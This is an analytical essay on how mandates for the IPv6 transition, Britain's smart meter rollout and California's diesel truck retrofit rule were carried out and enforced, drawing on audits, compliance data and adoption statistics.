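Every packet of data on the internet carries the addresses of its sender and recipient. An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. That seemed plenty when the internet adopted IPv4 in 1983, but it is less than one per person today. The central stock of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011 and the North American stock in 2015, according to *If Not Now, When?*, an HSToday article by a former technology co-chair of the Federal IPv6 Task Force. An IPv6 address has 128 binary digits, which GAO says allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses.

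Engineers couldn't just make the old addresses longer. A machine that understands only IPv4 expects a 32-bit address at a fixed place in the packet. It has no room for IPv6's 128 bits, so it can't reply to a machine that has only an IPv6 address. According to APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), a blog post from the Asia-Pacific address registry, early designers looked for a protocol that could incorporate IPv4 unchanged. None proved workable, so IPv4-only and IPv6-only machines need a translator between them.

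An early adopter therefore has to run both systems, which is called dual stack. Suppose 10 percent of websites support IPv6. A company that adds IPv6 can reach the same sites as before, but has two systems to configure and secure. It would save money by dropping IPv4, but it can't do that until nearly all the sites and customers it needs have moved too. A company that waits loses nothing, because the early adopters keep IPv4 running. Browsers hide the difference from users by trying IPv6 first and falling back to IPv4 after a brief delay.

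### Sharing and selling old addresses

The shortage was also less severe because machines can share an address, so 4.3 billion addresses can connect more than 4.3 billion machines. A home router gives each phone and laptop a private address that works only inside the home, and replaces it with a single public address on outgoing packets. The router also gives each connection its own port number, out of 65,536, so that it can match replies to connections. Many internet providers now use this technique, called network address translation (NAT), for whole groups of customers. If a provider reserves 1,000 ports for each household, one address can serve 65 households. At that rate, IPv4 could connect about 280 billion households.

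Sharing IPv4 addresses through network address translation (NAT) requires extra equipment and makes it hard for an outside machine to start a connection to one behind the translator. Kundra (2010), in *Transition to IPv6*, gave the end of NAT as one reason for federal agencies to switch. APNIC argues that running NAT is no simpler than running the translators that let IPv6 users reach IPv4-only sites. That may be true for a company building a new network, but a provider that has already paid for its NAT equipment has less reason to switch.

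Owners can also sell IPv4 addresses they don't need. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann (2025), in *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption*, mention the marketplaces that arose from the shortage and Amazon's move in 2023 to charge its cloud customers for IPv4 addresses. A price gives growing companies some reason to prefer IPv6 and owners some reason to free up old addresses. But newcomers who badly need an IPv4 address can buy one, and companies that already own enough pay nothing extra. The exhaustion of the stock in 2011 was therefore very different from the start of the year 2000, because every address already in use kept working and only new and growing networks had a problem.

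### The curve so far

*The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* (Monga and Buraglio, 2026) dates the first IPv6 specification to 1995 and the standard that replaced it to 1998. Adoption then barely moved for over a decade. Google found that under 1 percent of its users had IPv6 in 2012, when large internet companies switched it on together for World IPv6 Launch. The share first reached 50 percent in spring 2026, 28 years after the 1998 standard and 14 years after the launch. By comparison, chip cards took six and a half years from Visa's announcement to reach half of American in-person payments.

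A reader commenting under APNIC's post points out that IPv6 adoption has grown in close to a straight line since 2018, by about 10 percentage points every three years. The curve is therefore not logistic, since a logistic curve that climbed from 1 to 50 percent in 14 years would be growing by about 8 points a year at the halfway mark. If the current pace continues, Google's figure will reach 90 percent around 2038, about five years later than a logistic curve would suggest.

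Other counts produce very different results. In the table, Google's and APNIC's figures come from APNIC's post, and the count of website hosts comes from CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*. The last two rows are from Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann.

| What the figure counts | Date | IPv6 share |
|---|---|---|
| Google users who connect over IPv6 | April 2026 | 50% |
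| Internet users able to use IPv6, weighted by country (APNIC) | April 2026 | 42% |
| Website hosts that support both systems | August 2026 | 54% |
| Traffic through AMS-IX, a large internet exchange in Amsterdam | 2025 | about 8% |
| Popular websites that work fully without IPv4 | 2025 | 12.5% |

APNIC places online ads that run a small test in the viewer's browser. It weights each country's result by its number of internet users, because Google may show the ads mostly in Tunisia one day and mostly in Brazil the next. Google's own figure is an unweighted share of its users. Another commenter on the post argued that Google leaves out China and that including it would raise the total to 65 or 75 percent. APNIC includes China and still gets a lower total than Google, which is evidence against this claim unless APNIC's ads reach too few people there to measure the country well. Cloudflare, which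 delivers websites for other companies, reportedly sees about 40 percent, but it counts web requests instead of people.

Monga and Buraglio describe IPv6 as about half of global internet traffic, but Google's similar figure is a share of users. At the Amsterdam exchange, IPv6 makes up 8 percent of traffic. The share across the whole internet is probably higher, because big video and social media companies use IPv6 heavily and keep copies of their content inside internet providers' networks, so much of their traffic never crosses an exchange.

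Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann monitored the routers of five homes in Los Angeles for six months. IPv6 carried most of the internet traffic in four of them. The fifth home used the most data, and its devices seem to have had IPv6 turned off, so IPv6 carried only 43 percent of the five homes' combined traffic. In one home the IPv6 share fell sharply while the residents were away for spring break. Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann conclude that people's browsing and streaming mostly use IPv6, while background traffic from idle devices tends to use IPv4.

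A website can also have IPv6 and still not work without IPv4. Most pages load scripts, fonts and advertisements from other companies' servers, and one server that supports only IPv4 can break the page. Singh examined 8,500 websites in 28 countries for the Internet Society in *The Web Looks IPv6-Ready Until You Look Beneath the Surface*. IPv6 worked for 67 percent of the sites' own addresses, but for only 47 percent of the outside domains they relied on. If a page needs three such domains and each has an independent 47 percent chance of supporting IPv6, about one page in ten will load completely without IPv4.

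### The federal mandates

All three federal orders came from OMB, the White House budget office.

| Order | Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Main networks able to carry IPv6 | June 2008 | Probably met, with little actual use |
| 2010 | Public websites, email and other public services on IPv6 | September 2012 | 16% of domains |
| 2010 | Internal software that uses the public internet | September 2014 | Apparently unfinished in 2020 |
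| 2020 | 80% of networked assets on IPv6 only | September 2025 | No published count |

Evans (2005), in *Transition Planning for Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)*, told agencies that their backbones, the main networks linking their offices, must be "using IPv6" by 30 June 2008. A footnote defined this loosely enough that a backbone running both IPv4 and IPv6 would pass. Route Fifty's *Agency planning for move to IPv6 needs improvement, GAO says* (2006) reports that 10 of 24 major agencies had no policies or means of enforcement. But the test was easy, since an agency had only to send IPv6 packets across its backbone and then email the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to say so. Shortly before the deadline, IT World Canada reported that 10 agencies had sent the email and that OMB expected the other 14 to follow within days.

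Federal News Network later wrote that most agencies missed the 2008 deadline. But in September 2008, a network engineer at one agency wrote in NANOG's *hat tip to .gov hostmasters* that the goal had been met, though nobody had to use IPv6. He is probably right about the formal test, since he was writing at the time and the test required so little. Federal News Network's account is more accurate if the goal was a network that people used.

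The order cost little to carry out. Some people selling IPv6 had said the government would need to spend $10 billion or more. Evans told IT World Canada that agencies had instead bought compatible equipment as they replaced old machines, and had spent a little extra on training.

Kundra's 2010 order called for working IPv6 services, not just equipment that could support them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the services from outside instead of having agencies assess themselves. NIST's *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status* explains the method. A monitor tries to reach each domain's website, its mail servers and the name servers that translate its web address into a number. It marks the domain complete only if at least one server for each service the domain offers responds over IPv6.

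On the day of the 2012 deadline, 16 percent of 1,494 government domains had completed the move to IPv6 and 47 percent had made no progress, according to Route Fifty's *Graded on a curve* (2012). The share of complete domains rose by 3 percentage points in the last two days, so the deadline did prompt some action. Nephos6's *OMB 2012 Recap* (2013) gives later figures of 28.7 percent for websites and 15.6 percent for mail. By the start of March 2020, seven and a half years after the deadline, the largest agencies had completely moved 412 of 826 public services, or about 50 percent, according to figures in Nextgov's *OMB to Agencies* (2020).

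In *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)*, Vought (2020) told agencies to begin removing IPv4. Agencies had to run at least 20 percent of their networked assets in IPv6-only environments by the end of fiscal year 2023, 50 percent by the end of fiscal year 2024 and 80 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025. The order exempted national security systems and let public services keep an IPv4 connection for outside users. Vought also reminded agencies to finish the work due in 2012 and 2014.

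Singh's figure of 37 percent doesn't measure how close federal agencies came to their target of having 80 percent of assets use IPv6 alone. Singh reports that "only 37% of federal assets" were doing so, but the same post gives 37 percent as the share of American government websites with an IPv6 address. A site with an IPv6 address usually has an IPv4 one as well, and a count of websites leaves out the laptops, printers and internal servers that make up most of an agency's equipment.

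There seems to be no official total. HSToday found that no agency had publicly announced reaching 80 percent by October 2025, and takes this as a strong sign that most fell well short. The author helped shape the policy and wants stricter enforcement, but the inference is reasonable, since an agency that had succeeded would probably have said so. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) missed even the 20 percent milestone. In July 2025, eleven weeks before the final deadline, its chief information officer was still explaining how to apply for exemptions (Pandya, 2025, *Guidance for the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6*).

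Many agencies may not know how many devices they have, which would leave them unable to calculate whether they have reached 80 percent. Evans had asked them for a complete inventory by June 2006. Twenty years later, GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only 15 of 22 civilian agencies had an inventory of their connected sensors, building controls and similar equipment.

### The cost of running both

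In 2010 Kundra expected agencies to keep IPv4 "into the foreseeable future". Ten years later Vought called running both IPv4 and IPv6 overly complex and unnecessary. Until an agency turns off IPv4, its staff have to maintain two sets of addresses and security rules, and attackers can look for mistakes in either. HSToday's claim that this doubles the "attack surface" is surely too precise, because many attacks exploit programs that work the same way over both protocols.

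Running IPv4 and IPv6 together also hides faults, because when IPv6 breaks, software quietly falls back to IPv4 and nobody reports a problem. Buraglio works on ESnet, the US Energy Department's research network, which has run two floors of its offices without IPv4 for nearly six years, using translators to let staff reach websites that support only IPv4. *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* (2026), an account of his talk published by ARIN, the North American address registry, quotes him as saying that "removing IPv4 reveals gaps" in software, hardware and documentation. HSToday describes similar gaps in some equipment that agencies had bought as IPv6-capable, which could carry IPv6 traffic but lacked the matching security and monitoring tools.

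A GPU that fell back to running programs without a proof, much as card readers fall back to the magnetic stripe, would count as capable of checking proofs but would not protect anyone.

### Mandates or a need for addresses?

Mobile operators adopted IPv6 much faster than most other network operators. They had to connect huge numbers of new phones after IPv4 addresses had become scarcer, and they could give each phone an IPv6 address alone and translate its traffic to sites that only supported IPv4. According to ARIN, many subscribers have carried such a phone for nearly a decade without knowing it. APNIC's main example is Reliance Jio in India, a newer company that built its network around IPv6 because that was cheaper. Older providers wanted a return on what they had already invested in IPv4.

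Need probably explains more of India's high adoption than its government mandate does. India required government agencies to adopt IPv6 by 2012, but the order did not cover ordinary phone users. *WikIPedia* (2025) cites adoption of 77 percent in India and 7 percent in Serbia. In the United States, the first country to set a date for its federal networks to adopt IPv6, the figure is only a little over 50 percent. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* attributes Brazil's growth to two decades of investment, policy and training, so need isn't the only possible cause.

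Government websites are a better place to look for an effect of mandates. A website needs very few addresses, so a shortage can't be why its owner switches. Singh found IPv6 on 93 percent of government sites in India, 87 percent in Australia and 96 percent in Egypt, all countries with official targets or strategies. Egypt's strategy is recent, so it may explain little of the adoption there. Viet Nam aimed for at least 90 percent of government portals by the end of 2024 and has 42 percent, even though IPv6 adoption among its general population is ahead of America's. Each figure is also a single measurement, in some cases taken years after the order, with no earlier measurement for comparison.

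In 2012, NIST's monitor tracked IPv6 adoption in both American government and industry. Shortly before the September deadline, about 11 percent of federal domains had completed the move to IPv6, compared with 1 percent of industry domains, according to Nextgov's *Many agencies to miss IPv6 deadline* (2012). Both groups could buy the same equipment, and neither had a pressing need for more addresses for its websites. The industry list was mainly large companies, whose sites may have been harder to convert, but a tenfold gap is difficult to explain without the mandate. An executive at Akamai, which delivers websites for other organisations, told Route Fifty that federal customers had pressed the company to show its plans for IPv6.

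The federal lead doesn't seem to have lasted. IPinfo's *The State of IPv6 Across US Government* found IPv6 on 27.1 percent of the .gov domains it classed as "Federal & Other", while CircleID gives 30 percent for the websites of about a million high-ranking domains in March 2026. The comparison is rough because IPinfo's group includes any domain it couldn't assign to a state, county or other local body. That may also partly explain why its figure is well below the roughly 50 percent NIST counted for the largest agencies' services in 2020. IPinfo found IPv6 on only 7 of 160 military domains, although the Defense Department has had an internal mandate since 2003.

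Much of the recent growth came from providers turning IPv6 on by default, rather than from mandates or need. Cloudflare does this for its customers, and it serves 71 percent of the .gov domains that have IPv6. If those domains didn't have IPv6, the share of .gov domains with it would fall from 20 percent to about 6 percent, although some of their owners might have switched anyway. CircleID reports the same pattern across the wider web, where a few hosting and email companies account for a substantial part of the increase. A default works well because it costs the website's owner nothing and nobody has to replace a machine.

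### A failure or a slow success

IPv6 could be called a failure because it was meant to replace IPv4 but has mostly been added alongside it. A new company still needs at least a share of an IPv4 address, or a translator run by someone else, to reach the whole internet. Organisations that adopted IPv6 early have been paying to run both systems for up to two decades. Few can drop IPv4, because few popular websites work fully without it.

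APNIC disagrees, arguing that companies sensibly moved when their own costs and growth justified it, and that the internet is not a "command economy". The internet grew from millions of users to billions without a cutoff date for old equipment, and IPv6 came to carry much of the traffic in the networks that needed it most. ARIN reports that IPv6 now carries 80 to 90 percent of ESnet's high-energy physics traffic, and that physicists are removing IPv4.

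If the purpose was to let the internet keep growing, APNIC has the stronger argument. But its explanation for the slow pace does not fit the federal government, which could order its agencies to switch and had included IPv6 in its purchasing rules since 2009. The agencies missed the 2012 deadline by years and seem to have missed the 2025 one too. Their networks still worked if they kept IPv4. HSToday blames the delays on a shortage of trained staff, competing priorities and incomplete products, but also on the lack of any real penalty for missing a deadline.

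## Audits of smart meter programmes

Britain's energy suppliers have paid millions of pounds for missing smart meter targets, a penalty American federal agencies never faced over IPv6, yet the programme is still unfinished more than six years after its first deadline. A smart meter records gas or electricity use every half hour and sends the readings to the supplier, so nobody has to visit to read it. To install the system, however, someone must enter each home, replace a meter for each fuel and add a communications hub. Householders in Britain may refuse, so the legal duty falls on the suppliers and requires only that they take "all reasonable steps".

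### Six targets

The government announced in 2008 that it would make suppliers install smart meters, and in 2011 it planned to finish in 2019. It has since set or proposed five other targets. Most of the history below comes from the National Audit Office's *Update on the rollout of smart meters* (2023), the second of two audits for Parliament used here. The share for September 2024 comes from Current± (2024), a trade publication. DESNZ, the energy department, which took over the programme from its predecessors, gives the share for the end of 2025 in *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain* (2026) and the latest share in *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026).

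| Set in | Target | Share of meters that were smart at about that time | Share at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | All homes and small businesses by the end of 2019 | under 1% | 37% |
| 2013 | The same by the end of 2020 | 2% | 42% |
| 2019 | 85% by the end of 2024 (proposed, then withdrawn) | 37% | 65% three months before |
| 2020 | All by the end of 2021 | 42% | 50% |
| 2023 | 80% of homes and 73% of small businesses by the end of 2025 | 57% | 71% |
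| 2026 | All remaining homes by the end of 2030 | 72% | – |

Half of all meters were smart by the end of 2021, nine years after the suppliers' legal duty began. Suppliers were already behind before the pandemic. In early 2018, most forecast that they would reach 70 to 75 percent by the end of 2020. At the end of 2019 they had reached 37 percent, so they needed to add at least 33 percentage points in a year, but they had never added more than ten.

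### The first generation of meters

The National Audit Office's *Rolling out smart meters* (2018) traces much of the delay to a decision to start early. Each supplier ran its own communications system for its first-generation meters. When customers switched supplier, about 70 percent of these meters "went dumb" because the new supplier couldn't communicate with them, and someone had to read them by hand again. The plan was to fix this with a central network for all suppliers, run by the Data and Communications Company (DCC), and a second generation of meters designed to work with it.

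The 2011 plan had the network running by mid-2014. It did not open until November 2016 because its specifications had become more complex than expected and the DCC took longer than planned to fix defects. Suppliers installed the first second-generation meter in July 2017.

The government encouraged suppliers to install first-generation meters before the network was ready, and counted them towards the suppliers' obligations. As a result, by June 2018 suppliers had installed 12.5 million first-generation meters, compared with 5.4 million in the business case, and 10,000 second-generation meters, compared with about 23 million. About 943,000 smart meters were operating as ordinary ones. The department had set a date after which first-generation meters would no longer count, but postponed it four times. By then it could not halt installations without disrupting the companies that made and fitted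 the meters.

The National Audit Office found that nobody had assessed whether going faster was worth the cost, even though the largest benefits were not expected until 2020 to 2050. The department replied that without a firm date suppliers would have underinvested and kept asking for more time. That may justify a firm date, but it is a weaker argument for installing meters that the central network could not yet support. A mandate for proof-checking hardware could go wrong in the same way if it rewarded manufacturers for fitting components before anyone had settled the standard for proofs.

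### Installed and working

The number of smart meters that had stopped sending readings peaked at the end of 2020 at 4.6 million, nearly a fifth of those installed. It fell to 3 million by March 2023 as the DCC and the suppliers moved first-generation meters onto the central network. They had moved 11 million by May 2023, but about 4 million had not yet been moved, and the DCC had warned that technical limits might keep more than 500,000 off the network permanently.

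There has been little progress since then. In June 2026, 3.1 million smart meters were still in "traditional mode", DESNZ's term for a smart meter that doesn't communicate with the supplier. Of Britain's 57.5 million meters, 72 percent were smart or "advanced", a type that some small businesses use. Excluding the meters in traditional mode reduces that to 67 percent, assuming that all the advanced meters worked.

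Even that figure may overstate how well the meters work. Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, found that 36 percent of people with smart meters regularly have to send in readings themselves. Part of the difference is that DESNZ counts meters while the charity counts households, and a household with two meters has a problem if either fails. But this can't explain most of it. According to DESNZ, 3.8 percent of homes have a smart electricity meter in traditional mode, and 6.4 percent have a smart gas meter in that mode. Even if no home had both, these homes would make up only about 14 percent of homes with a smart meter. The rest of the gap could come from meters that work intermittently, or from homes with one smart meter and one old one.

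Suppliers told the auditors that annual targets encouraged them to install new meters instead of repairing broken ones, because only new ones counted towards the targets. The department disagreed, since suppliers also have a duty to keep meters working. The suppliers' account seems more convincing, given that the department has now strengthened that duty. Since May 2026, suppliers have had to take all reasonable steps to get a failed meter working within 90 days of learning of the failure, according to *Supplier Smart Metering Installation Targets* by Ofgem, the energy regulator.

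### Reluctant customers and missing installers

In 2022 the government replaced the general duty with binding yearly targets for each supplier. The 13 large suppliers with targets installed 3.7 million meters that year against a combined target of nearly 5 million. Only one met its targets for both gas and electricity, and it accounted for 0.6 percent of the group's installations.

Suppliers told the National Audit Office that they were running out of households that actively wanted a smart meter. The auditors had warned of this in 2018. Suppliers also had fewer than 6,000 installers in September 2022, over 1,000 fewer than in March 2020, and they were reluctant to train more because competitors often hired them away. Coverage was lowest where visits were hard to arrange or the technology worked badly. In March 2023, 43 percent of electricity meters in London were smart, compared with 62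 percent in the East Midlands. London has more flats and private tenants, and installers there struggle to park.

The department and Ofgem blamed the suppliers. They pointed out that some suppliers had met their targets, and that 37 percent of people without a smart meter said in November 2022 that they would seek or accept one within six months. If all of them had got one, the share of meters that were smart would have risen by about 17 percentage points by the following spring, but it rose by about ten points in nearly two years. Either many of these people didn't follow through or the suppliers never reached them, and the installation figures can't be used to tell which.

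Suppliers paid little for missing the 2022 targets. Ofgem announced that six suppliers would pay £10.8 million for falling 1,026,628 meters short, or about £10.50 per missing meter. Installing a gas and an electricity meter together cost a supplier £256 on average in 2021, or £128 per meter. Suppliers that paid still had to install the meters later, so they could cheaply postpone the installation cost but not avoid it. According to New Power's *Six suppliers make redress totalling £10.8M after falling short*, Ofgem accepted the payments, which were formally voluntary, and did not carry out a full investigation.

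### What the auditors could and could not see

Statistics on installed meters show that the programme was late. The National Audit Office could say more about why, because it read unpublished government papers, including the 2013 business case, the risk register and briefings for ministers. The briefings consistently gave 2018 as the year when first-generation meters would join the central network. The earliest written acknowledgement it found that this would be difficult was from March 2018.

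The auditors also found that installation in 2017 cost 50 percent more than the department had assumed. The department's estimate for the whole programme rose from £11 billion in 2016 to £13.5 billion in 2019, although the later figure covers four more years. Suppliers pay most of this and recover some or all of it through energy bills. By 2023 the department was collecting cost data every year but had not added up what the programme had cost so far, and the auditors did not calculate a total either.

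Audits are less useful for questions that the people involved dispute. The National Audit Office described the argument between suppliers and the department over who was to blame for the missed targets, but did not settle it. Its evidence from suppliers included a focus group of four companies invited by the industry's trade body. Neither audit could show how many meters Britain would have today if it had waited for the second generation.

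### Sweden and Germany

Sweden began installing smart electricity meters in 2003 and took seven years to reach at least 95 percent of homes. Italy's network companies ran separate programmes that took about five years each. These times exclude planning before installation began. On the same basis, Britain has taken more than 13 years to reach 72 percent.

In Sweden, the companies that run the local electricity networks were responsible for installing smart meters. In most European countries these companies also own the meters. A network company serves every home in its area, so it can work through one street at a time. Britain made energy suppliers responsible instead. It had 72 of them in 2018, with customers scattered across the same streets, and competition law limited how far they could coordinate. The government had considered using the network companies in 2009 but rejected the idea,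 partly because changing the rules on meters would take extra time and partly because it thought suppliers had a closer relationship with customers.

Ownership probably mattered, but Sweden's task was also easier. Its programme covered only electricity, while Britain's also included gas meters and in-home displays, all of which have to communicate with each other. Britain also let householders refuse a meter, and in 2018 the Netherlands was the only other European Union country that did. Italy started with a voluntary scheme and later made the meters compulsory.

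Germany gave the job of installing smart meters to network operators and separate metering companies. ntv's *Deutschland hat jetzt mehr als drei Millionen Smart Meter* (2026) reports just over three million smart meters in September 2026 and calls the rollout sluggish, though the German regulator says it is improving. Britain had 18.8 million smart electricity meters by March 2023. Much of the gap was deliberate, because Germany had concluded that smart meters were worth the money only in homes using at least 6,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and originally required them only there. A fair measure of Germany's speed would be the share of those homes that have a smart meter.

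The European Union aimed for 80 percent of consumers to have smart electricity meters by 2020, but it exempted countries whose own studies found that the costs outweighed the benefits. By 2014 only 14 of the 27 countries that the European Commission surveyed had firmly decided on a full rollout. Sweden, Finland and at least some of Italy's networks passed 80 percent years early. Britain had chosen a full rollout, but only 59 percent of its electricity meters were smart in March 2023, more than two years after the target date.

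### The pace needed for 2030

About 15 million old meters remained in British homes in June 2026. Replacing them all by the end of 2030 would mean installing about 3.3 million smart meters a year.

| Period | New smart meters installed per year |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 4.9 million |
| 2019 | 4.4 million |
| 2022 (large suppliers with targets) | 3.7 million |
| 2025 | 2.8 million |
| April to June 2026, homes only, at an annual rate | 2.0 million |
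| Needed in homes until the end of 2030 | 3.3 million |

Suppliers would therefore have to install first-time smart meters about two thirds faster than they did in spring 2026, for customers who have so far said no or not replied. Suppliers have made roughly a million visits a quarter since 2022, but a growing share are to replace smart meters that have worn out or that depend on the 2G and 3G networks. Replacements made up 14 percent of installations in homes in early 2022 and 53 percent in spring 2026. If replacements continue at the spring 2026 rate, suppliers will have to increase total installations by about 30 percent to meet the 2030 date. They could put off some replacements, which aren't due until 2033, but they would then have more to do in the three years before that deadline.

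The gap between two sets of rules may also have contributed. The old yearly targets expired in December 2025, and the new yearly milestones do not become binding until January 2027. New installations in homes in the second quarter of 2026 were about 30 percent lower than a year earlier. We would expect this drop if suppliers respond to binding targets, though the growing need for replacements could also explain it.

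If suppliers keep to the spring 2026 pace, about 6 million old meters will remain in homes at the end of 2030, and 89 percent of home meters will be smart. If they instead replace the same fraction of the remaining old meters each quarter, which is plausible when the easiest customers go first, about 8 million will remain and 85 percent of home meters will be smart. Some respondents to the consultation for DESNZ's *Smart metering policy framework post 2025* doubted that 100 percent was possible and suggested figures between 78 and 94 percent.

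The department declined to set a lower figure or to define "all reasonable steps", and householders can still refuse a smart meter. Manufacturers have largely stopped making old meters for the British market, but the department told the National Audit Office that companies could refurbish some they had removed.

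## Compliance data on diesel engine retrofits

In 2008 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, adopted a rule requiring owners to clean up or replace diesel trucks already on the road. Eight years later, only 66 percent of the state's heavy trucks complied. Since 2020, owners of outdated diesel trucks have been unable to renew their registration, whereas British households can refuse a smart meter and keep their old one. By the end of 2020, 98 percent of heavy trucks complied. It is harder to tell how much of that rise came from refusing registration, and how much cleaner the trucks became.

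### Filters and old engines

Diesel exhaust contains fine soot, which contributes to cancer and to heart and lung disease. A diesel particulate filter is typically a block of porous ceramic in the exhaust system. Its channels have plugs at alternate ends, so the exhaust must pass through the walls, which trap the soot. The soot burns off when the exhaust gets hot enough, but if the exhaust stays too cool, the filter gradually clogs.

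Filters have been standard on new American heavy trucks since the 2007 model year. Most engines from 2010 onwards also have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which breaks down nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog. But standards for new engines don't affect older trucks, and heavy diesel engines can last for decades, so CARB regulated the engines already in use. Its Truck and Bus Regulation covers diesel vehicles over 14,000 pounds that operate in California, including those registered elsewhere. In 2019 CARB estimated that the rule covered up to 1.4 million vehicles, of which 400,000 were registered in California.

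The table gives the final schedule for trucks over 26,000 pounds, from CARB's *Enforcement Data*. Each deadline fell on 1 January.

| Engine model year | Filter required from | 2010 or newer engine required from |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | – | 2015 |
| 1994–1995 | – | 2016 |
| 1996–1999 | 2012 | 2020 |
| 2000–2004 | 2013 | 2021 |
| 2005–2006 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2007–2009 | Already standard | 2023 |

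The owner of a 1998 engine could comply by retrofitting a filter, but the filter would satisfy the rule for only eight years. An owner who installed it three years late would get only five years of compliance from it, so the case for replacing the whole truck grew stronger with delay. The oldest engines needed no changes until 2015, presumably because CARB expected owners to scrap many of them before then.

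### The operators who had already paid

The dates in the table are later than the original deadlines. The recession had cut trucking activity before the rule took effect in January 2010. In response, CARB moved the first deadlines back a year and delayed engine replacement by two or more years for most fleets. It also dropped the filter requirement for some lighter trucks. Nobody challenged these changes in court.

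A second round of extensions went less smoothly. The California Court of Appeal recounts the history in *John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, Inc. v. State Air Resources Board* (2018). In October 2013, CARB's staff reported that about 20,000 California trucks still needed a filter, nearly 15,000 of them in fleets of three trucks or fewer. Owners of these small fleets had the most trouble borrowing money, and each would need at least one compliant truck from 1 January 2014. In November, CARB announced that it would take no action before July against owners who had ordered a filter or a replacement truck, or had applied for a grant or loan they were eligible for. Amendments in 2014 gave small fleets more time for their second and third trucks. Trucks that worked only in areas with cleaner air got up to four extra years.

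Lawson, a Fresno company that had already paid to comply, sued together with the California Trucking Association. Other operators had told CARB that competitors who hadn't upgraded could undercut them on price, which might bankrupt some compliant firms. Late upgraders might also pay less for the same truck, since CARB's staff expected prices of used compliant trucks to fall during the extra time. The association's chief executive complained in Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, that firms had spent millions "only to have the rules of the game changed midway through."

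CARB had rewarded early compliers by letting them use their existing filters for longer and count a filter fitted before 2012 towards another truck in the same fleet. But these concessions only reduced future costs, so they would have been of little use to an operator who had already replaced every truck.

The appeal court ruled against CARB in January 2018. CARB had argued that it needed to study only how the amendments affected competition between Californian firms and firms elsewhere. The court decided that CARB also had to consider harm to Californian firms that had complied on time, and to answer their evidence properly. It also required a fuller environmental review. CARB's own figures implied that the amendments would add 21 tons of NOx a day in 2017 compared with the original rule, though both versions would lead to the same emissions by 2023. The court did not hold that a regulator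 must keep to its original dates.

The ruling came more than four years after CARB first announced the extra time, so it was probably too late to restore much of the early compliers' lost advantage. But it affected owners still relying on the 2014 options. CARB's *Contractors and Truck Owners* warned that these options would be unavailable or have different conditions in 2019. Owners who had planned around the amended rule could now complain, as Lawson had, that the state had changed the rule after they had made their decisions.

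### A compliance rate that fell as trucks got cleaner

Heavy Duty Trucking reported that 90 percent of trucks with 1996–1999 engines, the first group due, were in compliance, including those whose owners had registered for one of the rule's exemptions instead of fitting a filter. Transport Topics' *CARB Truck and Bus Regulation Compliance Declined in 2015* later reported that the rate for all heavy trucks had fallen from 85 percent to between 70 and 75 percent in two years.

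CARB thought that the phase-in explained part of the drop, which is plausible given how it calculates the compliance rate. It counts the trucks that have missed a deadline and divides by all trucks, including those with no deadline yet. If 20 trucks in a group of 100 are due and 15 comply, five have missed the deadline and the rate is 95 percent. If another 40 fall due the next year and 30 comply, a total of 15 have missed a deadline and the rate drops to 85 percent, although three times as many trucks now meet the requirement. Some owners may also have delayed in the hope of another extension, but the figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

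According to CARB's *2017 Annual Enforcement Report* (2018), 66 percent of California's heavy trucks in fleets of one to three complied in 2017, compared with 91 percent in fleets of more than 100. The smallest fleets still had just over half of the state's 57,262 non-compliant heavy trucks.

CARB did much better where it had few sites to monitor. By December 2017, nearly all of the roughly 5,000 diesel engines in cranes and other cargo-handling equipment at ports and rail yards met the separate rule for that equipment. CARB attributes this success partly to the engines being at only about 100 sites. A proof-checking mandate might similarly be much easier to enforce on chips in large data centres than on DNA synthesisers scattered among small laboratories.

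### Refusing registration

At first CARB audited one fleet at a time, which could take several years, and in 2017 it investigated only 595 fleets. In January 2018 it switched to a quicker procedure. CARB sent the owner a letter listing the trucks that seemed not to comply, and the owner had 30 days to reply or ask for more time. If this didn't resolve the matter, CARB sent a notice of violation with another 30 days to respond. It then fined the owner and asked the Department of Motor Vehicles to block the truck's registration. CARB had been able to place such blocks since 2007, but the new procedure let it reach that stage faster.

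CARB's *2019 Annual Enforcement Report* (2020) records that in the first two years, the agency sent notices of violation for 32,293 vehicles, and 23,673 of them lost their registration. CARB collected just over $5 million in penalties, or about $155 for each vehicle with a notice. A fine of that size would hardly persuade anyone to replace a truck, so the threat of losing registration must have mattered far more.

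A law signed in April 2017 made the process automatic by requiring the Department of Motor Vehicles, from January 2020, to check that a truck complied before registering it. CARB sent certified letters in advance to 69,425 owners. The table gives compliance rates for trucks over 26,000 pounds. The 2016 and 2020 rates come from CARB's *2020 Annual Enforcement Report* (2021), the 2017 and 2021 rates from its *2021 Annual Enforcement Report* (2022), and the 2018 and 2019 rates from the 2019 report.

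| Year | California trucks | Trucks from other states |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 66% | – |
| 2017 | 77% | 73% |
| 2018 | 79% | – |
| 2019 | 88% | 86% |
| 2020 (automatic denial begins) | 98% | 88% |
| 2021 | 98% | 93% |

One passage in the 2019 report gives 77 percent for 2016, but the report's chart and two of the other reports give that figure for 2017. If 66 percent is right for 2016, about a third of the total rise came before CARB introduced its quicker procedure.

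Trucks from other states provide a rough comparison group because California can't block their registrations. Between 2017 and 2019, while CARB was placing blocks case by case, compliance rose by 11 percentage points among California trucks and 13 points among the others, so the blocks probably explain little of the rise among California trucks in those years. In 2020, California trucks gained 10 points and the others only 2, which is considerably better evidence that automatic denial worked. The comparison is imperfect because owners in other states may replace their trucks at a different rate.

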